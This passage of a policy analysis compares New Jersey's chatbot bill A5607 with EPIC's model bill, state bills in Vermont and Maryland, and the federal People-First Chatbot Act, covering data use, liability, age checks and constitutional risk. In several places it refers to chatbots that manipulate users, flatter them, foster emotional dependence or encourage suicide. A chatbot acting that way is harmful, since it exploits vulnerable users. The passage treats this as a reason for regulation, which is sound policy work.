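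The opt-out from profiling is similarly limited. According to Orrick, it covers automated processing that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether someone gets a loan, a home or a job. A label like "anxious, awake at night" that a provider uses to keep Ruth talking would not normally lead to such a decision. A5607 would restrict both the label and its use, unless Ruth had asked for something that required it.

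The existing law is stronger in some respects. Ruth can ask a large provider to delete her chats now, without waiting two years. The provider also needs her consent to process sensitive data, including health information, so it may already need permission to use what she writes about her insomnia. For consumers aged 13 to 16, the Act requires their own consent to targeted advertising, the sale of data and the profiling it covers. If A5607's sponsors set the age for parental consent at 18, Ruth's son would need her permission to use a chatbot at all, but he could still agree on his own to a shop's targeted advertising.

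Providers could comply with both laws by following the stricter rule each time, but they would have to keep two sets of notices and consent records, which was Lestock's complaint about the similar bill in Maryland. A provider that sold Ruth's chat log after she had opted out of sales could also be penalized under both laws, owing up to $10,000 for a first violation of the Data Privacy Act and another $5,000 under A5607.

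New Jersey added a third law on 30 June 2026, when it approved an act regulating data brokers, data collectors and the handling of certain sensitive information (LegiScan, *NJ A5328*, 2026). That act covers the trade in personal data more generally, while A5607 would prevent a provider from selling the chat log to a broker.

The most important difference for Ruth is who can enforce these rules. Under the Data Privacy Act, only the Attorney General can sue, so if a provider ignores her request to opt out, she can complain but can't take it to court. A5607 would let her sue in the Superior Court, where she could recover $5,000 for each violation plus her lawyer's fees.

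## The New Jersey committee hearing and the objections raised

Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen introduced A5607 on 5 October 2026. Anthony Angelozzi is a co-sponsor. In the bill's first vote, on 19 October, the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it five to one, with one abstention, and referred it to the Appropriations Committee. Danielsen chairs the Public Safety committee, which helps to explain why the vote came within two weeks, because committee chairs in New Jersey largely decide which bills their committees hear.

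The hearing was due to start at 10 a.m., and Pizarro reported the vote at 11:27. A summary line attached to that report says "the Assembly" passed the bill, but only the committee had voted.

### What the supporters told the committee

Kara Williams, one of the model bill's three authors, testified for EPIC. According to EPIC, she told the committee that A5607 would limit companies' ability to "continue exploiting users' personal data" and that the liability rules were equally important.

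In its written testimony, EPIC urged the legislature to act now. "Because chatbots are almost entirely unregulated, these harms will only grow," it argued in a passage that Giella quotes. This claim is hard to reconcile with EPIC's 2025 guide for law enforcers, unless "unregulated" means only that few laws deal specifically with chatbots.

The share of New Jersey adults who have used chatbots is probably well above the one third in EPIC's testimony. Giella cites a 2025 Rutgers University study in which 57% of the state's residents had used ChatGPT at least once and 59% favoured strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks. That support for regulation is encouraging for the sponsors, but it concerns AI in general and predates A5607, so it does not show that people want careful companies to pay for injuries.

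Beverly Brown Ruggia spoke for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, a state advocacy group. She told the committee that chatbots affect people of all ages and that the state "can't rely on promises by tech CEOs". EPIC similarly argued that many major companies had repeatedly shown they would not voluntarily put safety ahead of profits. Gadget Review cautioned that this was an advocacy position, not a neutral finding. Even if EPIC is right, its argument supports binding rules of some kind, but not necessarily strict liability.

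Danielsen's explanation made the bill sound milder than it is. He said it would make a chatbot a product and ensure that the provider was "taking care not to cause injury", but a provider that took care could still be liable under A5607. Members who relied on the chair's explanation may therefore have thought the bill was closer to existing law. New Jersey judges sometimes consider sponsors' statements when a statute is unclear, so a company could cite Danielsen in court to argue that the legislature never meant to drop the requirement of a defect.

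### A no, an abstention and a hesitant yes

The two members who did not vote for the bill were both Republicans. Antwan McClellan voted against it, and Pizarro gives no reason for the vote. Paul Kanitra abstained, speaking of "cavemen on the side who didn't discover fire" and were now trying to stamp it out. He apparently meant people who wanted to regulate AI without having built it. In that remark, he objected to regulating a new technology too hastily but did not identify any clause he wanted to change.

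Carol Murphy, a Democrat, admitted to "certain reservations" but voted yes. The bill would still have passed four to two if she had voted no, but her hesitation suggests that the sponsors cannot count on every Democrat's vote on the Assembly floor.

Pizarro also reports that the committee left questions open about how effective the bill would be, including uncertainty about where it would apply. The official statement for A5607 refers to "a user" without specifying whether that person must live in New Jersey or be in the state while using the chatbot. Suppose Ruth lives in Newark and works in Manhattan. At her office, she asks a chatbot about sleeping tablets, then takes one at home and falls on the stairs. New Jersey has an interest in her injury, but the conversation took place in New York. The opposite problem arises if a tourist from Ohio uses a chatbot in Wildwood, because the conversation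 takes place in New Jersey but the user lives elsewhere.

The state's Data Privacy Act deals with this by protecting New Jersey residents and covering companies that do business in the state or aim their products at people there. The sponsors of A5607 could take the same approach.

Even with clearer wording, New Jersey courts could not hear cases against some providers. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-cutting machine badly injured a New Jersey worker's hand. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the machine's English manufacturer in New Jersey, because the company had sold through an American distributor and had not directed its business at the state. A student in Oregon whose homemade chatbot had one user in New Jersey might succeed with the same argument, but OpenAI could hardly make it, because it has a great many users there.

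### Costs, and fifty versions of a chatbot

Neither Pizarro nor Giella reports any testimony on A5607 from a technology company or business group. The New Jersey Business and Industry Association testified the same day about three other AI bills, all sponsored by Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy, which a committee discussed without voting. *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* (Seewald, 2026) quotes the association's analyst Jack Ramirez, who warned that the costs would be "detrimental" to small and medium-sized AI companies. Ramirez wanted one federal framework instead of a patchwork of state rules, and said companies might not offer some products in New Jersey.

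Ramirez was most concerned about another bill, which would require certain developers to make disclosures to the Attorney General, so his testimony does not show that the association opposes A5607. But his point about small companies applies at least as well to A5607, which would require monthly risk assessments and apparently has no exemption based on company size.

According to Seewald, Macurdy argued that companies would strengthen their safeguards if civil liability affected their profits. The same reasoning supports A5607 even on a literal reading, under which careful companies also pay damages. A provider would still avoid a damages award for each injury it prevented. The reasoning is weaker for injuries that no affordable precaution would prevent, because liability then compensates the user and raises the provider's costs without making the chatbot safer.

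Ross Barnes, who founded the British AI consulting firm Galahad, was less worried about a patchwork of state laws. He told Giella that if one state treated chatbots as products, others would follow, and companies would build to the strictest standard "rather than run fifty versions". Barnes and Ramirez could both be right, about different companies. If OpenAI left New Jersey, it would give up a state where more than half the residents have tried its product, while a start-up with 40 customers there could block them and lose very little.

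EPIC's *Gadget Review* extract of 5 November also includes a criticism of the damages. A critic named Christie, whom the ABA Journal had quoted, warns that they would create "outsized litigation exposure". This concern is reasonable as long as it is unclear what counts as one violation. Capping the damages for each user, or defining a violation, would address much of the concern and still let people sue.

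### Would providers have to watch their users?

A5607 has also drawn an objection on privacy grounds, even though a privacy group helped to design it. A notice from EPIC dated 4 November links to an article on *Reclaim the Net*, a website that covers online privacy and censorship, headlined "New Jersey Wants 'Accountable' Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?" A company that has to pay for its users' injuries and treat children differently may well want to know more about who its users are and what they are going through, though how much more depends on the particular duty.

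The monthly risk assessment need not involve much monitoring. A provider can ask its staff, or another AI model, to pose as a suicidal teenager and record how the chatbot responds. Simulated conversations are less useful for detecting harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence, so a provider might want to study real chats for those. The Attorney General's rules could require the provider to use a small sample and remove names first.

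The duty not to injure users adds to the pressure on providers to detect when someone is in danger, because they may be liable for a user's suicide. The people who sued OpenAI in November 2025 alleged that it could have interrupted dangerous conversations and chose not to. To interrupt such a conversation, software has to identify what it is about.

If Ruth mentions suicide, the chatbot can give her a crisis line number without anyone else finding out. But a cautious provider might also flag her account, show the conversation to an employee or call the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it already sent some conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who could refer them to the police. The statement for A5607 doesn't mention requiring or banning any of these steps. If the bill follows EPIC's model bill, its limits on profiling would not apply to processing for user safety.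 If the sponsors left out the model bill's warrant rule, police could generally obtain a file of flagged chats with an ordinary warrant.

According to the statement, a provider must "retain in a portable and readily-usable format" any of a user's chat logs and let the user download them at any time. This rule is probably meant to let users see and keep their own conversations, but read literally, it could force a provider to store chats that it would otherwise delete. ChatGPT, for example, has offered a temporary mode whose chats OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days. Providers that let people use a chatbot without an account might also have to start identifying them to give each person the right logs.

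A court would have good reason to reject the literal reading. That reading would conflict with the right to delete personal data under the Data Privacy Act, and it would defeat the purpose of a two-year limit meant to reduce how much providers store. The sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting the duty to logs the provider has chosen to keep.

### Finding out who is a child

Age checks are the most serious part of the privacy problem. Most of the bill's rules protect all users, as Winters and colleagues intended in trying to make chatbots "safer for everyone". Providers can follow those rules without knowing anyone's age. A5607 also lacks the June text's rule about disabling risky features for minors, which would have given companies another reason to identify minors.

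If A5607 copies the ban in EPIC's model bill on training on minors' messages, a provider can comply by not training on any chats from New Jersey. A parental consent rule would be harder to comply with, because the provider would need a parent's permission before answering a child at all. The provider would be responsible if it knew, or should have known, that the user was too young.

The age the sponsors chose therefore matters. A threshold of 13 would overlap with the federal children's privacy law, which many companies already deal with by excluding younger children, while a threshold of 18 would cover every high-school student who uses a chatbot for homework. Suppose 10,000 New Jersey teenagers used a chatbot without a parent's permission, and a court found that the provider should have known. At one violation each, the civil penalties would total $50 million. Many companies would rather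 check everyone's age than take that risk, so Ruth might have to show her driving licence before asking a chatbot about insomnia.

A clause stating that the law requires no age checks might not help much. Joe Mullin made this argument about the federal KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety bills, in a June 2026 Techdirt article. One part of the package says it doesn't require age verification, but Mullin argued that the legal risk in the rest would lead many companies to check ages across their entire platforms. The comparison with A5607 is imperfect because Mullin was partly objecting to having different age rules for different services. But A5607 creates a similar incentive to check ages, and its penalty of $5,000 per violation strengthens that incentive.

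The bill's limits on data use offer only partial protection here. They would stop a provider from selling Ruth's chats and restrict its use of them for advertising. But the sale ban and the two-year limit apply to chat logs, and a photograph of a driving licence uploaded to a separate age-checking page is not part of a chat log. The required security program must protect personal data as well as chats, so it would cover the photograph, but security can still fail. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users.

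A5607 would probably be a clear privacy gain for adults who never have to prove their age. If the age for parental consent is 18, many people could give chatbot companies more sensitive documents than they do now, in return for stronger privacy protections for their conversations. The sponsors could reduce that risk by setting the age at 13 and requiring companies to delete anything collected for an age check as soon as the check is over.

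### The votes still needed

On 17 November, A5607 was still in the Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. The bill would require the Attorney General to write detailed rules and supervise a new set of companies. The committee can also amend the bill, so its review is the sponsors' next opportunity to address the doubts about scope, chat logs and age.

A5607 would then need 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate. Giella mentions no companion bill, a matching version that a senator introduces so both chambers can work on a proposal at the same time. Without one, the Senate would normally take up A5607 only after the Assembly had passed it. The sponsors have until January 2028, when the current legislative session ends. Democrats control both chambers, and Governor Mikie Sherrill is also a Democrat. She could sign the bill, veto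 it, or use a conditional veto to send it back with the changes she wants.

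## EPIC's campaign for chatbot laws in Vermont and Maryland

EPIC and its partners had been promoting the People-First Chatbot Bill in other states for nine months when A5607 reached its first committee in New Jersey. They began in Vermont, where Representative Monique Priestley and 19 co-sponsors introduced it as H.784 in January 2026.

EPIC described this on 22 January as "an important first step", although a similar Arizona bill may have come slightly earlier. BillTrack50 (2026) dates that bill to 20 January. The Vermont House gave H.784 its first reading on 27 January, though Priestley may have filed it some time earlier.

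Priestley said that chatbots were learning from people, inferring sensitive information about them and shaping their daily lives. In 2024 Governor Phil Scott vetoed a general privacy bill that she had championed, partly because it let individuals sue companies, which H.784 would also have allowed.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the regulation of chatbots* (2026) copies the January text almost word for word, including the advertising ban, the hourly notice, the liability rule and the awards of $5,000. It sets the age for parental consent at 18, the stricter of the two options in the model bill. Vermont's Attorney General and county prosecutors could enforce the law, but municipalities could not.

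A few small changes made the bill stricter. H.784 moves the ban on promising confidentiality from the disclosure rules, which cap statutory damages, to the data rules, which don't. If a chatbot told Ruth on 10 nights that her chats were confidential, she could receive $50,000. H.784 also requires providers to "actively mitigate any risks of harm", which read literally includes even small risks, and it doesn't limit this duty to what the Attorney General's rules require.

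The summary at the front of H.784 mentions privacy, disclosure and access to data but not liability, so a busy legislator could easily have missed the clause that makes providers liable for injuries even when they have been careful.

The bill went to the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, and the Vermont General Assembly records no further action. It died when the legislature adjourned its two-year session on 29 May, as VTDigger's *Debate over ICE masking bill complicates, for a moment, end of session* (2026) reported. Priestley would have to reintroduce it in 2027. Priestley's much narrower H.783, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to chatbot disclosure requirements* (2026), stalled in the same committee despite having three more sponsors, so the first bill's breadth may not have been the main problem.

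### The case for S.B. 827

Maryland legislators considered two chatbot bills in 2026. EPIC supported S.B. 827, Senator Katie Hester's version of the model bill, and criticised H.B. 952, which covered only companion chatbots.

EPIC (2026) told the Senate Finance Committee on 10 March that two-thirds of teenagers had used a chatbot and that 30% used one every day. It also said that the share of adults who had used ChatGPT had doubled in two years, to more than a third. These figures, from the Pew Research Center, show that a chatbot law would affect many people, but they don't measure how often chatbots cause harm. EPIC listed much the same harms as it later did in New Jersey and cited articles about some of them, but did not estimate how common they were.

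EPIC's main complaint was that companies use what people reveal about their mental health, addictions and family problems to build manipulative chatbots that encourage unhealthy attachment. If that is right, limits on data should also reduce emotional dependence, which helps explain why a privacy group wrote a bill about chatbot safety. But the model bill still lets a chatbot use the current conversation, which can be enough for it to flatter someone.

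EPIC also reported that a subcommittee of the Maryland Cybersecurity Council, a state advisory body, had unanimously endorsed S.B. 827 "without qualification". The subcommittee deals with digital rights, trustworthy AI and cybercrime. EPIC is a member, as it told the senators, so the endorsement was not independent.

Several business groups objected when the committee heard the bill on 12 March. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists the Association of National Advertisers and the technology trade group TechNet as opponents. The Maryland Bankers Association would support the bill only with amendments. Business Software Alliance's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), a letter to the committee's chair, raises concerns about the bill's liability rules.

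### How closely S.B. 827 follows the model

The Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026), the text of S.B. 827, is clearly based on the January text but changes much more of it than Vermont's bill does. It keeps the ban on selling chat logs or using them to target advertisements, the limit on profiling, the 10-year retention limit and the right to download chats. It also covers any chatbot that uses generative AI, whatever its purpose, so a customer-service bot that only picks replies from a script would be exempt.

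Some of Hester's changes are improvements. S.B. 827 defines a user as someone who interacts directly with a chatbot, while the model bill's definition covers any living person. S.B. 827 also makes clear that the hourly warning comes only after an hour of continuous use. The warning is harder to ignore because one version is always on the screen and another pops up and requires a response.

S.B. 827 protects children much less than the model bill, which bans training on the messages of anyone under 18. S.B. 827 allows such training for children under 13 if a parent agrees in writing, and treats teenagers like adults. Ruth's 15-year-old son could therefore consent to training on his messages himself. However, a child of any age could use a chatbot without a parent's permission, because the parental consent rule does not cover answering the child's messages.

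S.B. 827 also has a weaker rule on outside data. The model bill restricts using Ruth's shopping history to shape a chatbot's answers, but S.B. 827 restricts only its use for training. S.B. 827 also omits the wiretap warrant rule.

The biggest difference for users is how much they can recover, because S.B. 827 has no fixed award. Ruth could receive $50,000 for the 10 advertisements under the model bill. Under S.B. 827 she could recover only the $200 she spent on the supplement, plus up to $600 in punitive damages if the provider knowingly broke the law, so few lawyers would take her case on its own.

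EPIC told senators that S.B. 827 would require providers to mitigate any risks the Attorney General identified, but the bill doesn't contain that duty. It requires providers to test for safety every month, using methods set by the Attorney General, and to publish the findings. A company that found a danger could publish the finding and do nothing else without breaking the testing rule, though the bill's strict liability for injuries would give it a strong reason to fix the problem. EPIC seems to have described the model bill instead of Hester's version.

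S.B. 827 also has a drafting problem. It forbids companies from offering a chatbot "capable of" keeping chat logs for more than 10 years or using them to target advertisements. Almost any software that stores text can keep it that long. Under a literal reading, a company could break the law just by offering a chatbot, even if it never misused anyone's data. A court would probably avoid that result, but the model bill avoids it more simply by banning the conduct.

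S.B. 827 still treats chatbots as products and makes both the developer and the company offering the chatbot strictly liable for injuries. It separately allows lawsuits over defects in design, manufacturing or marketing. This gives plaintiffs another argument that strict liability covers injuries not caused by a defect, because the separate clause would otherwise be redundant.

EPIC asked for no amendments to S.B. 827, so it was evidently willing to give up the $5,000 awards and the warrant rule for a bill that covered chatbots generally and made companies liable for injuries. Both S.B. 827 and H.B. 952 died when the session ended in April, according to ungovr, a website that tracks AI laws.

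### EPIC's objections to H.B. 952

H.B. 952 got much further. Delegate Jason Buckel, a Republican, introduced it on 5 February, and the House passed it by 123 votes to 4 on 21 March, according to the legislative history in the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2026). Before the vote, delegates added a strict liability clause and on-screen warnings that closely match those in S.B. 827, as the amended text shows.

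Three days after the House vote, EPIC (2026) told the Senate Finance Committee that H.B. 952 was ineffective as drafted and could expose Maryland to expensive litigation, although the bill was popular and now contained EPIC's central idea. Kara Williams and two colleagues, Megan Iorio and Suzanne Bernstein, signed the letter and attached an edited version of the bill.

Part of their objection was that companies could not tell what the bill required. It imposed the data and complaint rules on a "controller" but never defined the term. It required the controller to remove harmful content after a complaint, the way a social media company removes a post. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to take down, and the useful remedy is to stop it from giving similar answers.

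Another clause limited the collection of personal data to what was necessary "to satisfy the requirements of this subtitle". Taken literally, the clause allowed a company to collect data to comply with the law but not to run its chatbot. EPIC deleted the clause and proposed more specific rules.

| Subject | House text | EPIC's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Prevent content "concerning" these subjects for users who express such thoughts | Prevent outputs that encourage suicide or self-harm, or affirm a user's decision to attempt it |
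| Sexual content for minors | Prevent content "concerning" sexually explicit conduct | Prevent explicit images and outputs that direct or induce a minor to engage in such conduct |
| Companion chatbot | Can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship | Simulates a friend or companion and recalls earlier conversations |
| Emotional data | Not for tailoring "algorithms" to increase use | Not for tailoring outputs to increase use |
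| Advertising | No specific rule | No use of personal data to target advertisements |
| Professional advice | No specific rule | No unlicensed advice in breach of state law, and no advertising of such services |
| Testing | No regular tests | Tests of the safeguards at least every six months |
| Injuries | Companies "may be held strictly liable" | Companies are liable even if they took all reasonable care |

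EPIC's letter called for a broader definition of a companion chatbot, but its amendments only partly broaden it. They narrow the exemptions for video games and other software, but the new definition covers only chatbots that remember earlier conversations. A company could avoid the definition by making a chatbot that forgets each conversation, even if the chatbot posed as a girlfriend for six hours straight.

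The amendments also do much less than the model bill. They do not restrict training on people's chats, ban the sale of chat logs or limit how long companies may keep them. EPIC was therefore willing to accept a companion chatbot law if it had clearer safeguards, some limits on data and the model bill's wording on liability.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed the bill for its own reasons and asked for amendments in a letter to the committee on 27 March (CCIA, 2026). The committee had already held its hearing by then. The official history lists no action after the hearing and does not explain why the bill stopped there. EPIC's letter may have contributed, since it gave senators who liked the idea of a chatbot law a reason to hesitate about this one.

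### Writing a law that can survive a lawsuit

EPIC's advice in Maryland reflects the principles behind the model bill, which are that a chatbot law should protect adults as well as children, cover all chatbots, and regulate how companies handle data and design their products rather than what people may read. In June, Winters and colleagues still covered all users and all chatbots, but they also added design rules that protect only minors.

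These principles are partly about preventing harm and partly about the First Amendment. The clearest example of the legal risk is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a case about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on websites that children are likely to use. Neither the model bill nor EPIC's letter on H.B. 952 names any case.

The California law required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it pushed companies into censoring lawful speech on the state's behalf. The court lifted the order blocking most of the rest of the law, including limits on the use of children's data, and told the lower court to reconsider those parts. The ruling gave drafters a reason to prefer rules on data to rules on content,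 but it did not establish that the data rules were constitutional.

EPIC praised Maryland's Age-Appropriate Design Code to senators and said S.B. 827 would build on it. NetChoice had sued to block the code in February 2025.

EPIC objected to the word "concerning" in H.B. 952 for the same reason. A chatbot that urges someone not to kill himself is producing content concerning suicide. The bill also required the chatbot to refer that person to a suicide hotline, which its ban on such content seemed to forbid. Similarly, a ban on content concerning sexually explicit conduct could cover a teenager's question about contraception.

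EPIC argued that a state is legally safest when it regulates harmful answers that a company would not claim as its own speech. OpenAI might defend ChatGPT's explanation of a political dispute as expression, but it would be unlikely to tell a court that it meant to encourage a user's suicide. This is a practical way to narrow a law, though EPIC acknowledged that the legal doctrine was unsettled. It does not fully answer Character Technologies' argument in *Garcia* that users have their own right to receive a chatbot's words, since that right might remain even if the company disowned those words.

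A law can also fail if its terms are so vague that people have to guess what it prohibits. H.B. 952 exempted some voice assistants if their answers were not "likely to elicit emotional responses". EPIC pointed out that a forecast of warm sunshine could please one person and disappoint another who was hoping for snow. A company could not know in advance whether its weather report would disqualify it from the exemption.

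EPIC said a broader definition, covering all chatbots, would be "more durable in court" but did not fully explain why. One likely reason is that exemptions can make a law depend on what a chatbot talks about, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that apply to some subjects and not others. H.B. 952, for example, exempted a bot inside another service only if, among other conditions, it did not share content about mental health, suicide or sex. EPIC deleted that condition. But a broader definition is not always safer, because a rule that restricts protected speech restricts more of it when applied to every chatbot.

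A rule that applies to users of all ages needs no age checks, so it avoids the common objection that such checks deter adults from lawful material. EPIC told Maryland senators that S.B. 827 was sound partly because it did not try to ban anyone from using chatbots.

That argument works less well for Vermont's H.784, under which a 17-year-old would need a parent's permission before a chatbot could process any message. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected the idea that states can generally require parental consent before children receive protected speech. Vermont could answer that its rule concerns data, but a teenager without that permission would still be unable to use the chatbot. Setting the age threshold at 13 would have reduced this problem.

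Courts can strike down rules on data too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescription records for marketing and barred drug companies from using those records to promote medicines. The Court ruled this way because the law singled out marketing while letting others use the same records. The model bill's advertising ban has a similar weakness, since it lets a company use chats for many other purposes but not to choose advertisements.

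Even so, the model bill has a better defence than Vermont's law had. It protects people's own conversations, which are often much more intimate than a record of a doctor's prescriptions. It also bans the sale of chat logs to almost anyone, whatever the buyer's purpose, and the Court in *Sorrell* suggested that a broader privacy law would have been easier to defend.

EPIC went too far when it told senators that S.B. 827 "does not restrict or regulate any content or expression". The bill would forbid chatbots from giving medical, legal or financial advice in breach of state licensing laws, which restricts what they may write. It would also make companies display warnings. Courts are more tolerant of short, factual disclosures, and "this is not a human" is hard to dispute, but an hourly pop-up is still state-required speech. The liability clause could also make companies pay for injuries caused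 by a chatbot's words. S.B. 827 was probably easier to defend than H.B. 952, but it still carried constitutional risk.

### Seven states and no reported enactment

By 10 July 2026, legislators had introduced the model bill in seven states, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). CFA gave no bill numbers and reported no enactments. New Jersey became the eighth state in October.

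| State | Bill | Relation to the January text | Last recorded step or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | H.B. 2737 | Similar definitions and rules on data | Sent to committee |
| Illinois | HB 5044 | Liability section only | Returned to the Rules Committee |
| Kansas | S.B. 499, probably | Chatbot liability and disclosure, combined with two other proposed laws | Died in committee |
| Louisiana | H.B. 791 | Follows it closely | Introduced |
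| Maryland | S.B. 827 and H.B. 1250 | Same main ideas, with weaker remedies | S.B. 827 died at the end of the session |
| South Carolina | S. 896 | Follows it closely, with errors | Sent to committee |
| Vermont | H.784 | Almost word for word | Died in committee |

The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 499* (2026) combined a "saving human connection act", which would make chatbot providers liable for injuries, with a design code for children's websites and a law against digital replicas of people. All three failed when the bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *KS SB499* (2026). The Louisiana bill, by contrast, contains almost all of the January text and little else, according to the Louisiana Legislature's official digest (2026).

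South Carolina's bill seems to be based partly on Arizona's. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Chatbot Protection Act* (2026) refers to "personality traits" in its definition of profiling, as does the Arizona Legislature's earlier *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements*, while the model bill refers to "personality". The South Carolina bill also changes the meaning of the model bill's liability clause by leaving out the word "even". The model bill makes a provider liable for injuries "even if" it took all reasonable care, while South Carolina's version makes it liable "if" it did. Taken literally, that clause would make a careful company liable for an injury, but not a careless company that dealt directly with the user.

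## The federal People-First Chatbot Act

Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas, both Democrats, introduced the People-First Chatbot Act as H.R. 9619 on 9 July 2026. In a statement the next day, EPIC (2026) said the sponsors had built the Act on its model bill. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

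The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives combines the January and June versions and adds several rules that neither contains.

| Subject | January text | June text | Federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose chatbots | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Parent's consent | Below 13 or 18 | Same | Below 18 |
| Profiling | No making or using labels for personality and behaviour, beyond an express request | Same rule for emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities | Restricts using labels for personality and behaviour, but not making them |
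| Keeping chat logs | Up to 10 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years |
| Deletion on request | No | No | Chat logs and personal data |
| Risk assessment | Monthly, for risks in the attorney general's rules | No set interval; covered harms, emotional dependence, compulsive usage | Monthly, for the risks in the June text |
| Risky features for minors | No specific rule | Provider must disable them | Same as June |
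| Award for data violations | $5,000 each, or actual loss | Same | Up to $10,000 each, or actual loss |
| Award for disclosure violations | $5,000 in total, or actual loss | Same | Up to $10,000 in total, or actual loss |
| Injuries | Chatbot is a product; provider liable despite all reasonable care | Same | Provider liable despite all reasonable care; no mention of products |

### Narrower scope and a right to delete

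The Act covers software that accepts open-ended questions and gives answers that are "not fully predetermined". It exempts a service that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. A parcel-tracking bot, for example, would be exempt. This exemption addresses much of the objection the wireless industry raised in Maryland.

The exemption is harder to apply to the chatbot on the website of Ruth's pharmacy. If the chatbot answers questions only about medicines, the pharmacy could argue that the chatbot's purpose is narrow. Ruth would then have no claim under the Act for her broken hip, although she would have one if ChatGPT had given her the same answer.

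The exemption also weakens a new rule on customer service. A business that uses a chatbot for customer service would have to say so at the start and transfer customers to a human in the United States on request. The rule uses the Act's definition of a chatbot, so it would not apply to the narrow bots that probably frustrate customers most. The rule could be expensive for a small shop with a more capable chatbot, because someone would have to be available overnight.

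The drafters do not seem to have matched the Act's definition of profiling to its restriction. They define profiling as inferring "emotional vulnerability or distinct behavioral characteristics", but they restrict only the use of labels for a user's "personality or behavioral characteristic". A label such as "spends more after midnight" describes behaviour, so the restriction clearly covers it. "Lonely and anxious" describes an emotional vulnerability, which only the definition mentions. A court would probably cover both labels, since the words about emotional vulnerability would otherwise have no effect.

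Ruth could have her chats deleted after a week instead of waiting five years. But the Act protects users from retaliation only when they look at their chat logs or refuse to let the provider train on them, so a provider might be able to charge her more if she asks for deletion. The five-year limit also has an exception for records that another law requires the provider to keep, but the deletion rule does not.

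The Act would require a parent's consent before a provider processed the chats of anyone under 18. A provider could record a minor's age without that consent, but only to apply its policy on harmful features. This is a sensible correction, because a provider cannot disable a feature for a 15-year-old if it may not record his age. The Act would still require parental consent for ordinary use, so the problems with age checks and teenagers' access to information would extend nationwide.

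### From state law to federal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, would write the detailed rules instead of the attorney general and would have a year to do so. The Act sets no starting date for most of its duties, so many of them would apply as soon as it became law, before companies had the official tests or notices.

States license doctors and lawyers, so the drafters removed the blank for each state's other licensed professions. They kept the ban on posing as a health, legal, accounting or financial professional and added therapists by name. They filled the blank for a warrant standard with the federal wiretap law. Congress, unlike a state, can restrict how the FBI obtains evidence, so the bill would also protect Ruth's chats from federal investigators.

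Like a state attorney general under the model bill, the FTC could not get a wiretap warrant for a provider's chat logs, because it investigates civil violations. It would have to rely on users who downloaded their own logs.

### Injuries without the word "product"

EPIC's statement on the Act repeats that "chatbots are products, not people", but the Act contains no such declaration. Product liability is mainly state law, which may be why the drafters left the declaration out. They instead created a separate federal claim under which a user who suffers an "injury in fact" through a chatbot could recover actual damages from the provider, even if the provider took all reasonable care.

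Because the federal bill does not refer to product liability, a court would have less reason to require proof of a defect than under the model bill. The federal claim may also cover more kinds of loss, because "injury in fact", the federal courts' test for who may sue, normally includes lost money. A user who paid a $3,000 tax penalty after bad advice would therefore have a much better claim than under Illinois HB 5044. However, a family suing under ordinary state product liability law would still have to persuade the judge that a chatbot is a product.

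Congress, unlike a state, could also remove a chatbot company's defence under Section 230. The Act does not mention Section 230, and it preserves existing defences. It even describes a chatbot as an "interactive computer service", the term Section 230 uses for the services it protects. To use the defence, a company would still have to show that someone else had provided the harmful information.

### Larger awards, especially for teenagers

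The FTC could seek civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 for each knowing violation of a consumer protection rule. State attorneys general could also sue, but they would have to notify the FTC and could not sue a company over the same violations while a federal case was pending. Unlike the model bill, the federal bill does not let district attorneys and municipalities enforce it.

The federal Act would let individuals sue over more kinds of violations than the model bill would. In New Jersey, Ruth's provider used her chats to choose 10 advertisements, sold the chats once and presented its advice as a doctor's four times. The model bill would give her $60,000. The federal Act would allow up to $120,000, and up to five times that if the provider broke the law knowingly. A judge could also award much less, because the federal amounts for these violations are maximums, while the model bill's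 $5,000 is a fixed sum.

The biggest change is for Ruth's son. Under the June text, only a public official could sue a provider for leaving a prohibited feature switched on for him. The federal Act would let him sue for his actual losses plus at least $50,000. The minimum would be $100,000 if the violation made him emotionally dependent or a compulsive user, and $250,000 if it led to his death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency.

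These sums would give companies a strong reason to remove dangerous features. They also increase the financial risk created by the vague definition of emotional dependence. If 1,000 teenagers showed that a prohibited feature had made them dependent, the provider would owe at least $100 million. Some providers would probably exclude minors.

### Would New Jersey's two-year limit survive?

Section 7 of the Act limits preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It leaves in place any state law or requirement that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. Congress would set a minimum, often called a floor, and states could go further.

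A5607's two-year limit on keeping chats should survive. The Act would let providers keep chats for up to five years, so a provider that deleted them after two would obey both laws. Because the Act sets no minimum period and lets users delete their chats immediately, a provider would have only a weak argument that early deletion protects users less by depriving them of evidence for a lawsuit. If a state allowed ten years, providers there would still have to delete chats after five.

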